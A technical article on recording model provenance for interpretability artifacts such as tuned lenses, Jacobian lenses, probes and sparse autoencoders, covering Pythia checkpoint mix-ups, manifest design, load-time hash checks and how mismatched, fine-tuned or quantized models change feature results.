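With the same setup, training on the standard data always came closer to the published weights than training on the deduplicated data, even though the published model's name contains "deduped". The gap between the two datasets was small, since going from 8 small batches to 32 changed the standard run's L2 distance by 1.39, about five times as much. But the gap didn't shrink as the setup approached the original. Switching the processor type, attention code or software version changed the distance by at most 0.02, so these differences can't explain the gap.

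The setup might have favoured the standard data regardless of the model. As a control, Li repeated the procedure with the deduplicated 70M model, which nobody suspected.

| Step of the 70M model | L2, deduplicated data | L2, standard data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 |

Here the deduplicated data came closer, as it should have, and the gap grew with training. This is good evidence that the method can identify the right dataset, at least for a small model.

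Another of Li's tests makes the result less certain. The Pile comes in preshuffled and ordinary editions. When he trained the 70M model for 128 steps on the ordinary edition of the deduplicated data, the distance was 5.14, slightly worse than the 5.06 from the wrong dataset. The arrangement of the text can evidently matter as much as whether duplicates were removed. His 2.8B tables compare one standard and one deduplicated run, so a model trained on deduplicated text in an unexpected arrangement might have produced a similar pattern.

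A comparison with the older v0 models counts against that explanation. At steps 1,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000, pythia-2.8b-deduped was closer to the v0 standard model than to the v0 deduplicated one. At the final step, its cosine similarity was 0.456 with the standard model and 0.418 with the deduplicated one. Li calls this an extremely noisy signal and the whole case "convincing but not conclusive evidence" that EleutherAI used the standard data, which seems about right. A 2.8B run on the ordinary edition of the deduplicated data would test the main alternative.

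Two years earlier, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) had left out the 2.8B model because of a "potential mismatch" between the checkpoints and the order of the data. The study estimated how much models remember of text they saw at particular steps, which requires knowing exactly what each step contained. It describes training as one and a half passes over the data, which fits the deduplicated models, since the standard ones made just under one pass. The mismatch was therefore probably in the deduplicated series, whose files Li found to be sound. Such a mismatch would be expected if the 2.8B model had been trained on a different dataset.

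If Li is right, the copied shards in the standard repository came from a model that was trained on the standard data, so the error in the training data and the error in the files would partly cancel out. But no checkpoint from the later 2.8B runs would then be known to come from deduplicated data, and comparisons that need one would have to use v0.

### Step labels that don't count steps

The step numbers in some v0 branch names can also mislead. EleutherAI trained the v0 versions of the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models with batches of about four million tokens instead of two million, so it needed only 71,500 steps to train them on the same amount of text. It then doubled the step numbers in the branch names. The branch step1000 of pythia-1.4b-v0 therefore holds the weights after 500 optimizer updates.

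The doubled label matches the token count, since 500 steps of 4,194,304 tokens and 1,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens both total about 2.1 billion. But it is twice the number of updates, which can mislead anyone comparing how far the weights move per step or matching a checkpoint to the learning-rate schedule. Later versions of these models use the smaller batch throughout, so their step1000 checkpoints do come after 1,000 updates. Recording both the number of updates and the number of tokens avoids the confusion.

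## Attaching a fingerprint to a lens, probe or sparse autoencoder

Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder has the right model in memory and can fingerprint it in seconds. People who download the autoencoder later have only the record that came with it, so that record should identify the model, the place where the artifact attaches, the settings for loading the model, and the artifact file itself.

### What to record

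A reader needs the model's name and full commit hash to find the model, and digests of its weights, configuration and tokenizer to check it. She also needs a digest of the artifact, because artifacts for different models can look alike. levmckinney, in *Lens Migration*, replaced the tuned lens files for 14 models, and those for GPT-2, OPT-125M and an early Pythia-160M are all exactly 28,353,795 bytes long. Each of these models has 12 layers and a width of 768, so each lens has 12 affine maps:

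12 × (768² + 768) × 4 bytes = 28,348,416 bytes

The remaining bytes are overhead. Any of the three lenses would fit any of the three models, and only the digests reveal a swap.

A model can also have several artifacts of the same kind. *Tuned Lenses* offers three lenses for the language model OLMo-3-1025-7B, each trained on different text. The model's fingerprint is the same for all three, so each lens's record also needs the name and version of its training data.

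The activation site is easy to get wrong because people count layers differently. The Transformers library can return the residual stream as a list with the embeddings at entry 0. Entry 12 is then the output of the twelfth block, which many other programs call block 11 because they count blocks from zero. Names for the site also vary, and lccqqqqq's *sae-locality-data* lists resid_post, resid and resid_out among those used for different models' autoencoders.

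An off-by-one error can be hard to see in the results. It happened with the Jacobian lens, a method that Anthropic released in July 2026 for reading what an intermediate activation disposes a model to say. According to the code's readme, *jacobian-lens*, the lens computes

lens_ℓ(h) = unembed(J_ℓ·h), where J_ℓ = E[∂h_final/∂h_ℓ]

Here h is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and J_ℓ is the average effect of a small change there on the final layer. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts to reproduce this calculation, all of which gave plausible numbers. One read the stream at a block's input instead of its output. The result still matched a published lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the remaining difference looked more like noise than a bug. The corrected code reached 0.9984. A record should therefore name the block, state whether numbering starts at 0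 or 1, and say whether the site is the block's input or output.

Loading settings matter because software can rearrange a model's weights without changing its predictions. GPT-2 multiplies its final normalized vector n by learned weights w, entry by entry, before the output matrix U turns the result into scores. Leaving out the bias,

scores = U·(w ⊙ n) = (U·diag(w))·n

TransformerLens has an option, fold_ln, that replaces the unembedding matrix U with U·diag(w), where w is the final normalization's weight vector. A tuned lens applies the final normalization itself, so the Tuned Lens tutorial on combining the two libraries turns fold_ln off. If it were left on, the lens could apply w twice, even though every file on disk would have the right digest.

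The record should also include the number format. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a Jacobian lens for Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters. It was fitted on the official 4-bit checkpoint, which has its own repository, using BF16 arithmetic. The fingerprint has to cover the 4-bit files because the original files hold different values. Hashing them would add little to the fitting time, which was about 18.6 hours on two machines with eight GPUs each. The 4-bit files are probably about 500 gigabytes, so hashing would take about a minute and a half at the six gigabytes a second that Arun and colleagues reached, or 15 minutes at a tenth of that speed.

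### An example manifest

A manifest for a sparse autoencoder might look like this, with placeholders for the digests and versions:

```json
{
  "record_version": 1,
  "artifact": {
    "type": "sparse_autoencoder",
    "file": "sae.safetensors",
    "sha256": "64 hex digits"
  },
  "model": {
    "name": "example-org/example-2b",
    "requested_revision": "main",
    "commit": "40 hex digits",
    "weight_files": {"model.safetensors": "64 hex digits"},
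    "weights_root": "64 hex digits",
    "config_raw": "64 hex digits",
    "config_effective": "64 hex digits",
    "tokenizer": "64 hex digits"
  },
  "site": {
    "block": 12,
    "first_block_is": 0,
    "point": "residual stream after the block",
    "width": 2304
  },
  "loading": {
    "dtype": "bfloat16",
    "quantization": "none",
    "attention": "sdpa",
    "fold_ln": false,
    "add_bos": true
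  },
  "data": {
    "name": "example-org/text",
    "commit": "40 hex digits",
    "context_size": 1024
  },
  "code": {
    "commit": "40 hex digits",
    "transformers": "version",
    "transformer_lens": "version"
  }
}
```

The entry weights_root is the digest that doesn't depend on sharding, and config_effective covers the settings in force after loading.

This manifest has to be a separate file, because writing a file's digest into the file changes the digest. But people often move an artifact without the files beside it, so it is safer to put the model's fingerprint in the artifact's own metadata as well, and to publish the artifact's digest elsewhere, such as in the paper.

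An activation cache also needs a digest of the token IDs, so that a reader can tell which text produced each row. A probe may need two links. For example, elrashid's probe for harmful prompts takes a sparse autoencoder's features as input, so its record should include the autoencoder's digest, and the autoencoder's record should include the model's digest.

The record for a merged artifact should list the digests of the artifacts it was made from. For example, the Inkling lens is a weighted average of two lenses, each fitted on 125 prompts. The repository includes both, so a reader can repeat the merge and check the result without redoing the 18.6 hours of fitting.

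### The check at load time

A program can use the manifest each time it loads the artifact:

```text
record = read_manifest()
stop if a required field is missing or empty
stop if there is a field the program does not know

stop if sha256(artifact file) != record.artifact.sha256

differences = []
for part in [weights, configuration, tokenizer]:
    if digest(part) != record.model[part]:
        add part to differences
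for setting in record.loading:
    if setting in use != recorded setting:
        add setting to differences

if differences is empty:
    status = "match"
else if the user gave an override and a reason:
    status = "override"
else:
    stop and print differences

load the model and artifact
save status, differences, reason and both fingerprints
    with the results
```

The program should hash the files before it loads them, as *ASCENT*'s programs do, and it must hash the same files that the loader will read. It can compare settings that depend on the loaded model, such as the effective configuration, right after loading finishes and before it computes any activations.

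Refusing to load is the safest response to a mismatch, but researchers will soon look for a way to disable the check if it rejects harmless changes such as a padded header. Comparing root digests and effective configurations avoids most of these false alarms. If the raw configurations differ but the effective ones match, the program can note the difference and continue.

A warning lets the researcher keep working, but it is easy to miss among the hundreds of lines a large job prints. If the program doesn't save the warning with the results, a colleague who later opens the table of scores won't know about it. Warnings suit differences that probably don't matter, such as a newer version of a plotting library.

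An explicit override allows deliberate mismatches, which can be good research. In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle trained a classifier on features of Google's Gemma 4 E4B to predict when the model would answer wrongly. After solarkyle rescaled each model's features, the classifier also worked on other Gemma models, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A check that rejected every mismatch would have blocked this experiment. With an override, the results would include both fingerprints and the reason for the mismatch.

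### The tuned-lens hashes

Configuration files in the tuned-lens collection can record the model's commit in `base_model_revision` and a hash of its output matrix in `unembed_hash`. Most of the lenses lack at least one of these values, and some lack both.

In early 2023, the configuration for the GPT-2 lens gave only its dimensions and two options, and did not identify the model. The weights file probably included a copy of GPT-2's output matrix, because the old loader could build a lens without the model and fill in that matrix from the file. The newer file stores only the affine maps, and the lens takes the output matrix from whatever model the user has loaded, so a user can now pair a lens with the wrong matrix.

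The migration that made this change, on 25 April 2023, also added a full commit and a hash to each of the 14 configurations. Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed* describes the hashing function as a way "to identify the model". But the migration misspelled the key as "unemebd_hash". A program that looked for "unembed_hash" would have found nothing, and would have skipped the check if it was written to continue without a hash.

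The old loader, which levmckinney kept in the migration script, warned about any key it didn't recognize, deleted it and continued. This is convenient when a configuration gains a new display option, but it would turn the check off if a fingerprint field were misspelt. The pseudocode above therefore stops at unknown fields.

On 21 May 2023, "Remove broken unembeding hashes" changed 28 configurations. The commit history for the Tuned Lens files lists it on the main branch as 7a724e0, so the maintainers did merge it. Afterwards the 28 lenses had these identifiers:

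| | Hash of the output matrix | No hash |
|---|---|---|
| Commit of the model | 0 | 14 |
| No commit | 6 | 8 |

The 14 lenses with a commit are the ones from the migration, for GPT-2, OPT, GPT-NeoX-20B and the older Pythia models. They lost the least, because a reader can still fetch the exact weights. The six with a hash are for LLaMA and models fine-tuned from it, and the change seems to have corrected the spelling of their key. The eight with neither are all for deduplicated Pythia models, including pythia-2.8b-deduped. They probably had a hash before the change, which would have been their only identifier apart from the name.

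levmckinney gave no reason why the hashes were broken. The misspelling can't be the whole explanation, since renaming the key would have fixed it. Number format is a possible cause. The old code converted the output matrix to 32-bit numbers, and a hash of that copy wouldn't match a hash of the same matrix in 16 bits. The LLaMA lenses arrived on 14 May, after the migration, so their hashes may have come from corrected code. One could test this by loading GPT-2 at the recorded commit, hashing its output matrix in each format, and comparing the results with the removed value, which begins 608e5024 and is still visible in the migration.

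The function's documentation doesn't specify whether the library refuses, warns or continues when a hash differs. Because the reference hashes were broken, a refusal would have made 22 good lenses unusable. A warning would have appeared even for people with the right model, who would have learned to ignore it. Whoever publishes a manifest should therefore run the check once against a fresh download of the model.

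If a lens has no record of the exact weights it was trained on, it may be possible to work them out from dates. levmckinney (2023), in *pythia-160m-deduped*, logged a run that started on 28 April 2023 and lasted about three hours and 39 minutes. The log gives the full commit of the training code but only the name of the model. A reader could make a good guess at the weights by looking up which commit the model's main branch pointed to that evening. However, the machine might have used an older cached copy, and the published lens might have come from another run.

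New lenses can have the same gap. Tuned Lens' guide *Training and evaluating lenses* lists what contributors should provide, including the model's name, the dataset, the training command and ideally a link to the log, but its example command gives no revision. It also describes an option to load the model in 8-bit form, but the configuration has no field for this. A later lens for Llama 2 7B again has a hash and an empty revision.

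The removed hashes are also getting harder to find. norabelrose has copied the lenses to a new Tuned Lens repository under EleutherAI's account. The new repository's history has only two commits, so anyone who starts there won't come across the migration or the later removal.

### Hashing only one matrix

The output matrix was a reasonable choice for a partial fingerprint, because a tuned lens uses it directly. A program can also hash it in memory without knowing where the model's files came from. In LLaMA-13B, the matrix has 32,000 rows and 5,120 columns, about 164 million numbers in all, or 1.3% of the model. But hashing all 26 gigabytes of 16-bit weights at six gigabytes a second takes only a little over four seconds, so hashing the matrix alone saves little time.

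A matching hash shows only that two models share that matrix. The lenses for LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B v1.1, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, have the same hash, beginning 86cefdfd. Either the fine-tuning left all 164 million numbers in the matrix unchanged, or somebody hashed LLaMA's matrix for both records. The two configurations differ only in the model's name. Vicuna's is given as "vicuna-original-13b", which has no owner prefix and looks like the name of a local folder.

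If the LLaMA and Vicuna matrices are identical, a check would accept each model's lens on the other. If somebody hashed the wrong model, the check might reject the Vicuna lens on Vicuna. Hashing both published matrices would show which explanation is correct.

Models that share an output matrix are probably common, because many people fine-tune with LoRA adapters that adjust only matrices inside the blocks. All models made this way from one base keep its output matrix, so they would all pass this check with the base model's lens.

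A partial fingerprint should cover every weight that the artifact depends on. For a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, those are the embeddings and the blocks up to its layer. A hash of the output matrix would cover none of these weights unless the model also uses that matrix for its embeddings. A tuned lens or Jacobian lens needs a fingerprint of the whole model.

If hashing everything is impractical, sampling weights from the whole model is better than hashing a single matrix. Suppose a program picks s random positions across all the tensors and hashes the values there. If a fraction p of the weights differ between two models, the chance that the sample misses every difference is

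(1 − p)^s

With 1,000 positions and 1% of the weights changed, the chance of missing the change is about 1 in 23,000. The people comparing models must use the same positions, so the record has to include the random seed. The method works well for catching accidental mix-ups between fine-tuned models, which usually differ in far more than 1% of their weights. It would almost certainly miss an edit to a single weight, and anyone who knew the positions could change other weights without being detected.

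### What current tools record

The Jacobian lens code is newer than the tuned-lens collection, but its readme also loads both the model and the lens by name alone. The card *jacobian lens*, for a collection of ready-made lenses, gives no commit or digest. A second card with the same title includes fitting code that loads each model by name in BF16, without a revision.

Some people who publish these lenses record more. solarkyle lists a revision "at fit time" for each of five models, such as fee6332c1aba for Gemma 4 E4B. The list includes both Gemma 4 12B and a modified version of it. These two models should have the same shapes, so the commit helps tell their lenses apart. But solarkyle gives only the first 12 digits of each hash, and Hugging Face's libraries need all 40. The loading example also doesn't use the revision.

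Other publishers mainly record how they fitted the lens. *jspace-lenses* calls its file "self-describing" because it contains the model's name and dimensions, the number of prompts and the creation date. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* records the dataset, the target layer and the number of skipped positions in each file. In *prabodha-lenses*, qbz506 provides a machine-readable manifest that links each model's name to a lens file and a layer. That repository has two lenses for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with different target layers, and qbz506 thinks a lens aimed at the final layer cannot show what happens in the middle of the model. A digest of the lens file would be as useful here as a digest of the model.

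Sparse autoencoder repositories also vary. The card for chanind's *SAEs for use with the SAELens library* lists four autoencoders by number and shows how to load them, but doesn't name a model. This is a test repository, and the autoencoders' own configurations may name the model.

Tools outside interpretability have the same problem. PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, saves the base model's name and has a field for its revision, but people often leave that field empty. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, logs the revision, commit and number format.

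| Tool or collection | Fields that identify the model | Other useful fields |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens | name | activation site, context size |
| Tuned Lens | name, dimensions, and a commit or output-matrix hash for 20 of 28 lenses | lens type |
| solarkyle | name, first 12 digits of the commit | prompts, number format |
| *jspace-lenses* | name, dimensions | number of prompts, creation date |
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | name | dataset, target layer, skipped positions |
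| qbz506 | name | lens file, layer |
| PEFT | name, revision (often empty) | adapter settings |
| lm-evaluation-harness | name, revision, commit | number format, task settings |

None of these has a standard field for a digest of the full weights. A full commit hash is the next best identifier while the repository exists, and the harness can log it automatically. The lens libraries could do the same, since the commit hash is available when they download the model.

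### Separate hashes for separate parts

TensorFlow has a fingerprint for its SavedModel format, which stores a model's program together with its weights. TensorFlow's *tf.saved_model.experimental.Fingerprint* lists separate 64-bit hashes for four parts:

- the graph of operations that the model runs
- the signatures, which define its named inputs and outputs
- the structure of the saved objects
- the checkpoint

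If only the graph hash differs, somebody has probably changed the program and kept the weights. The 64-bit hashes are too short to stop a determined forger but good enough to catch mistakes.

The fingerprint also includes a fifth value, a checksum of the saved model. TensorFlow leaves it out when joining the others into one identifier, the "singleprint", because it can change even when nothing important has changed. Interpretability records could likewise include the raw file digests for inspection, with only the root digest and effective configuration used to check whether the model matches.

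### Linking a result back to its data

An artifact's record ties it to a model, but a published score also depends on the data, the code and any thresholds that the researcher chose. Abramov (2026), in *AcroMELD*, built a chain of digests that covers all of these. AcroMELD is a model that finds the places in a PDF form where fillable fields should be. The chain has four steps:

1. Before training, the program computes an identity for the run from the data index, the model's specification, the pretrained checkpoint, the full configuration and the code, including the list of software dependencies.
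2. It stores these values in every checkpoint that it saves.
3. After training, it copies the selected checkpoint once and records its digest in a file that the program can create but not overwrite. The same file has digests of the chosen thresholds, the training summary and the history of scores.
4. It writes the final report with a SHA-256 digest beside it. The digests in the chain connect the report to the same checkpoint and thresholds.

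Abramov's evaluation program also couldn't open the external test data until the digests of the checkpoint, thresholds and completed run had passed their checks. This stopped anyone from adjusting the model after seeing the test. The frozen model scored 0.8477 in the one permitted evaluation, above Abramov's preregistered target of about 0.8290.

An interpretability project could use the same structure. A sparse autoencoder's record would contain the model's fingerprint, a probe's record would contain the autoencoder's digest, and the table of results would contain the probe's digest. If somebody retrained the autoencoder and saved it under the old name, its digest would no longer match the one in the probe's record, and the program would stop before producing a new table.

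Abramov says that the chain reveals when a reported checkpoint no longer matches its data or code, but doesn't make the experiment correct. Outsiders can't repeat every link, because Abramov can't redistribute the source PDFs, whose rights vary. They can compare the digest of the data index with the one in the report, but can't rebuild the index to check it.

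## How a mismatched model changes an interpretability result

If a researcher applies an artifact to the wrong model, the program usually finishes and returns believable numbers. The size of the error depends on the kind of mismatch and on which features the analysis uses.

### Why the program raises no error

A sparse autoencoder runs on any activation of the right length, and related models usually share that length. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* provides autoencoders for several sizes and versions of Gemma 3, at three sites in the network. Two versions of the same size have residual streams of the same width, so an autoencoder for one will run on the other.

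The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the strength of each feature as

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the wrong model produces x + δ where the right one produced x. For a feature with weights w and bias c, the value before ReLU changes from w·x + c to

w·x + c + w·δ

If the value was 0.4 and w·δ is −0.5, the feature drops to zero. If the value was −0.3 and w·δ is 0.5, a feature that was off appears with a strength of 0.2. A feature with a value of 20 barely changes. The result still looks normal because it is a sparse list of positive numbers with the usual labels.

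Many recent autoencoders, including Gemma Scope's, use JumpReLU, which outputs zero unless the value exceeds a threshold learned for each feature. If the threshold is 5, a drop in a feature's value from 5.1 to 4.9 changes its output from 5.1 to 0.

Two activations can point in almost the same direction and still differ enough to change an interpretability result. If they have equal length and cosine similarity c, the length of their difference δ is √(2 − 2c) times the length of the original activation x. At a similarity of 0.96, δ is about 28% as long as x.

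### A feature lost to mean subtraction

Features can change even when the weight files match and the model makes the same predictions. Some interpretability libraries rewrite the weights on loading so that the entries of the residual stream always have a mean of zero. For example, a stream with the three entries (3, 1, 2) has a mean of 2, so it becomes (1, −1, 0).

GPT-2 and Pythia apply LayerNorm to the residual stream before each block reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean before dividing by the standard deviation, so it gives the same result for both vectors. But a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream reads the vector before LayerNorm. The table shows a feature with weights (1, 0, 0) and a bias of −1.5.

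| | Original | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 1, 2) | (1, −1, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.22, −1.22, 0) | (1.22, −1.22, 0) |
| Feature before ReLU | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature after ReLU | 1.5 | 0 |

Subtracting a mean of m changes a feature's value before ReLU by −m times the sum of its weights. This has no effect on a feature whose weights sum to zero, but it may stop other features from activating.

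In TransformerLens, the center_writing_weights option does this. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes it as subtracting the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, including the embeddings. Everything the model adds to the stream then has a mean of zero, so the stream does too.

The trick doesn't work for Llama 2 or Gemma, because their normalization, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm would turn the two vectors into (1.39, 0.46, 0.93) and (1.22, −1.22, 0), so the model's predictions would change. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module therefore allows folding for RMSNorm only with centring switched off.

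TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists the processing options. Four of them are on by default in that mode, and they affect different artifacts.

| Option | What it does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| center_writing_weights | subtracts the mean from weights that write to the residual stream | the residual stream and each block's additions to it |
| fold_ln | moves the normalization's weights and bias into the next matrix | normalized activations |
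| center_unembed | subtracts the mean from the output matrix | raw output scores, but not probabilities |
| fold_value_biases | moves biases from attention's value vectors to its output | value vectors inside attention |

TransformerLens version 2 applied the first three options by default. The new loader in version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. A researcher who updates an old script and forgets that call will get uncentred activations from the same weight files. If she trained her autoencoder on centred activations, some of its features will now activate differently.

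The opposite mistake is to turn on compatibility mode just to get the old names for places in the model, because the mode also rewrites the weights. People who want only the names can set no_processing to True.

SAELens passes the options in its `model_from_pretrained_kwargs` setting to the model loader. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends setting `center_writing_weights` to False there in most cases. The library saves the training settings in the autoencoder's `cfg.json`, so a reader can look up what its maker chose. If `model_from_pretrained_kwargs` is empty, the reader also needs to know the loader's defaults at the time of training. For running a finished autoencoder inside a TransformerLens model, SAELens suggests loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, which skips centering and the other weight-processing steps.

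A mismatch of this kind doesn't always spoil the analysis. The Tuned Lens tutorial for GPT-2 leaves centring at its default, so under version 2 the lens is applied to centred activations, although it was presumably trained on uncentred ones. The tutorial still mostly reproduces the published finding about which layers help GPT-2 complete a range of years.

### Fine-tuned models

Confusing a base model with its chat version is probably the most common mismatch, and researchers have studied it the longest. The 2024 paper *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* tested this at layer 16 of Mistral-7B by replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions from either model's autoencoder. The chat model's loss (its average prediction error) was 1.70 with no replacement and 10.37 with the activations set to zero. The base model's autoencoder gave nearly the same loss as the chat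 model's own but used more features per token.

That comparison left out tokens with unusually large activations. These made up about 0.2% of the tokens in the two Mistral models, and most were beginning-of-text markers or line breaks. The swapped autoencoders reconstructed them very badly, and the errors spread to later tokens. With the first version of Gemma 2B, the swap failed even on ordinary tokens. Fine-tuning had changed that model's weights much more than usual, so the success with Mistral may not hold for other model families.

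The effect of a mismatch also depends on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) ran a similar test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. It inserted autoencoders from the base model and from the instruction-tuned model into the instruction-tuned model at six layers. The two sets of autoencoders behaved almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but differed at layer 27, the deepest.

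Both studies mainly measured how well the model predicts text after the swap. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, examined the features themselves by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and running the activations through autoencoders for the original model. The table shows the cosine similarity of each quantity before fine-tuning to the same quantity after, for autoencoders with 262,144 features.

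| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The first three tasks used 2,000 training examples and the last used only 50. At layer 22, the features changed far more than the activations did. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the activation changes, depending on the task, so features along that direction would move much more than others.

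These figures are consistent with the good results for Mistral. The Mistral study used a middle layer and measured loss, and even there the swapped autoencoder turned on extra features. The cosine similarities are also hard to interpret on their own. A few very large entries shared by all tokens can keep the similarity of raw activations high. We also can't tell from a feature similarity of 0.557 whether a particular feature still responds to the same idea, or how much of the change reflects something the model really learned.

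### Compressed models and caches

Quantized copies of a model are popular because they fit on smaller machines. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) measured how quantization affects features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan rounded the weights inside each model's blocks to between four and eight bits, then ran the same text through the original and rounded versions, using the same autoencoder for both. A feature "survived" if its strengths in the two runs correlated above 0.9.

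| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Perplexity, Pythia-70M | Perplexity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +1.0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | +2.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +14.7% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +71.2% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +371.1% | +46.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Duan's main claim is that perplexity can miss damage to features, since Gemma's improved at seven bits while nearly a fifth of its features fell below the cutoff. The Gemma evidence is shaky because the model's perplexity before any rounding was 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test with more context, both strangely high for this model on Wikipedia text. A missing beginning-of-text token is one possible cause. When a model predicts that badly, a small improvement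 may not mean much. On Pythia, perplexity got worse at every step, but a rise of 2.3% is too small to suggest that one feature in seven had changed.

The feature counts look more reliable. As a control, Duan compared Pythia with itself and got a correlation of exactly 1. But the counts depend on the cutoff. At six bits, 80% of Pythia's features survive with a cutoff of 0.8, and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. The study simulated simple rounding, and the more careful methods used to prepare models for release may do less harm at the same number of bits.

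Correlation also ignores scale. If every reading of a feature fell by half, the correlation would still be 1, but a monitor that raised an alarm when the reading passed a fixed threshold could stop working.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found more encouraging results for pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero. They pruned half the weights in the attention and feed-forward parts of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Autoencoders trained on the unpruned models worked almost as well on the pruned models as new ones trained for them. On one measure of how well Gemma kept its predictions, the original autoencoder scored slightly higher than the new one (0.852 against 0.824).

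Duan also pruned Gemma-2-2B, removing only about 16% of the weights, and found that just 39% of its features survived. Gupte and colleagues took activations into account when choosing which weights to remove, while Duan considered only the size of each weight. Both results could still hold for the same model, because an autoencoder can rebuild the pruned model's activations well on average even if many of its features no longer follow their old pattern. That would be a problem for somebody who wants to carry over a claim about a particular feature, but not for somebody who only wants a working autoencoder for the pruned model.

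People often compress activation caches to save disk space, which can also change the features an autoencoder finds. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) trained autoencoders on compressed caches from GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B and counted how many of the original features they recovered. Autoencoders trained on identical data from different random starts also find partly different features, so Yeung used that difference as the baseline. In every test, simple 4-bit compression lost more features than a new random start did. Standardizing each entry of the activation vector before compression fixed this without making the files larger.

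At the smallest training budget, running the model in BF16 lost slightly more features than a good 8-bit cache did. A cache's record should therefore include both the number format the model ran in and how the activations were stored.

### What each kind of mismatch looks like

The table lists the results expected from these studies and from the encoder's arithmetic. "Substituted loss" is the model's loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation.

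| Mismatch | Reconstruction error | Substituted loss | Probe accuracy | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model for chat model | a little higher, very high on outlier tokens | similar in middle layers, often higher near the output | often similar | usually similar, perhaps at another strength |
| Neighbouring checkpoint | similar late in training, higher early on | similar late in training, higher early on | similar late in training | similar late in training |
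| 8-bit copy | almost the same | almost the same | almost the same | almost the same |
| 4-bit copy | higher | higher | lower, especially for weak signals | less predictable |
| Next layer | somewhat higher | somewhat higher | slightly lower | similar |
| Wrong site, such as a block's output for the residual stream | very high | very high | near chance | weak or erratic |
| Changed configuration | depends on the setting | higher, as is the ordinary loss | depends on the setting | depends on the setting |
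| Mean subtracted | higher if the mean is large | may hardly change | lower if the mean varies | the same under LayerNorm |

Nobody seems to have measured every cell. The entries for neighbouring checkpoints are based on the fact that weights change slowly late in training, but fine-tuning can start with a sudden change. In Chopra's logical-inference run, feature similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.740 after the first 400 examples and to 0.557 after the remaining 1,600. Two fine-tuning checkpoints saved minutes apart may therefore need separate checks.

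A one-layer error is hard to notice because each block only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. The mistake is less likely with *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, whose card states which entry in the model's list of hidden states each layer number refers to.

The same configuration error can make one artifact unusable while barely affecting another. For example, a wrong epsilon in the normalization layers has most of its direct effect where activations are small.

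A mismatched model can reduce a linear probe's accuracy just by shifting its scores. The probe computes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold. If the mismatch lowers every sum by the same amount, the probe ranks the examples in the same order, but too few of them pass the threshold. Accuracy falls while the AUC, which depends only on the ranking, stays the same. A few labelled examples are then enough to set a new threshold. If the AUC also falls, the probe's direction separates the classes less well.

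Steering tends to be less sensitive to a mismatch because it adds a vector without any threshold. Mean subtraction doesn't affect it at all, since LayerNorm removes the mean after the researcher adds the vector, and the model's output is the same whether or not the library centred the stream. A successful steering experiment is therefore no evidence that an autoencoder is reading its features correctly at the same place.

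### Which checks catch which mismatch

A researcher who has no fingerprint to compare, or who has found a mismatch, can test the artifact directly, preferably starting with the model alone. If the model's ordinary loss on a fixed passage differs clearly from the recorded value, the weights, configuration or tokenizer is probably wrong. This test can't detect a wrong layer or a subtracted mean, since neither affects the model's predictions.

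The next test is to run the autoencoder and measure its reconstruction error, which takes a few lines of code. This test would reveal the random numbers in SAELens' example and most activations from the wrong site. But the error depends on the scale of the activations, so it is hard to interpret without the value that the autoencoder's maker got on the same text. The average number of active features per token, known as L0, is just as easy to compute, and in the Mistral experiment it changed when the loss barely did.

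The substituted loss shows whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs. People often report it as the percentage of loss recovered, which *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) measures relative to zero ablation, meaning a run with the activations set to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_sub) / (L_zero − L_clean)

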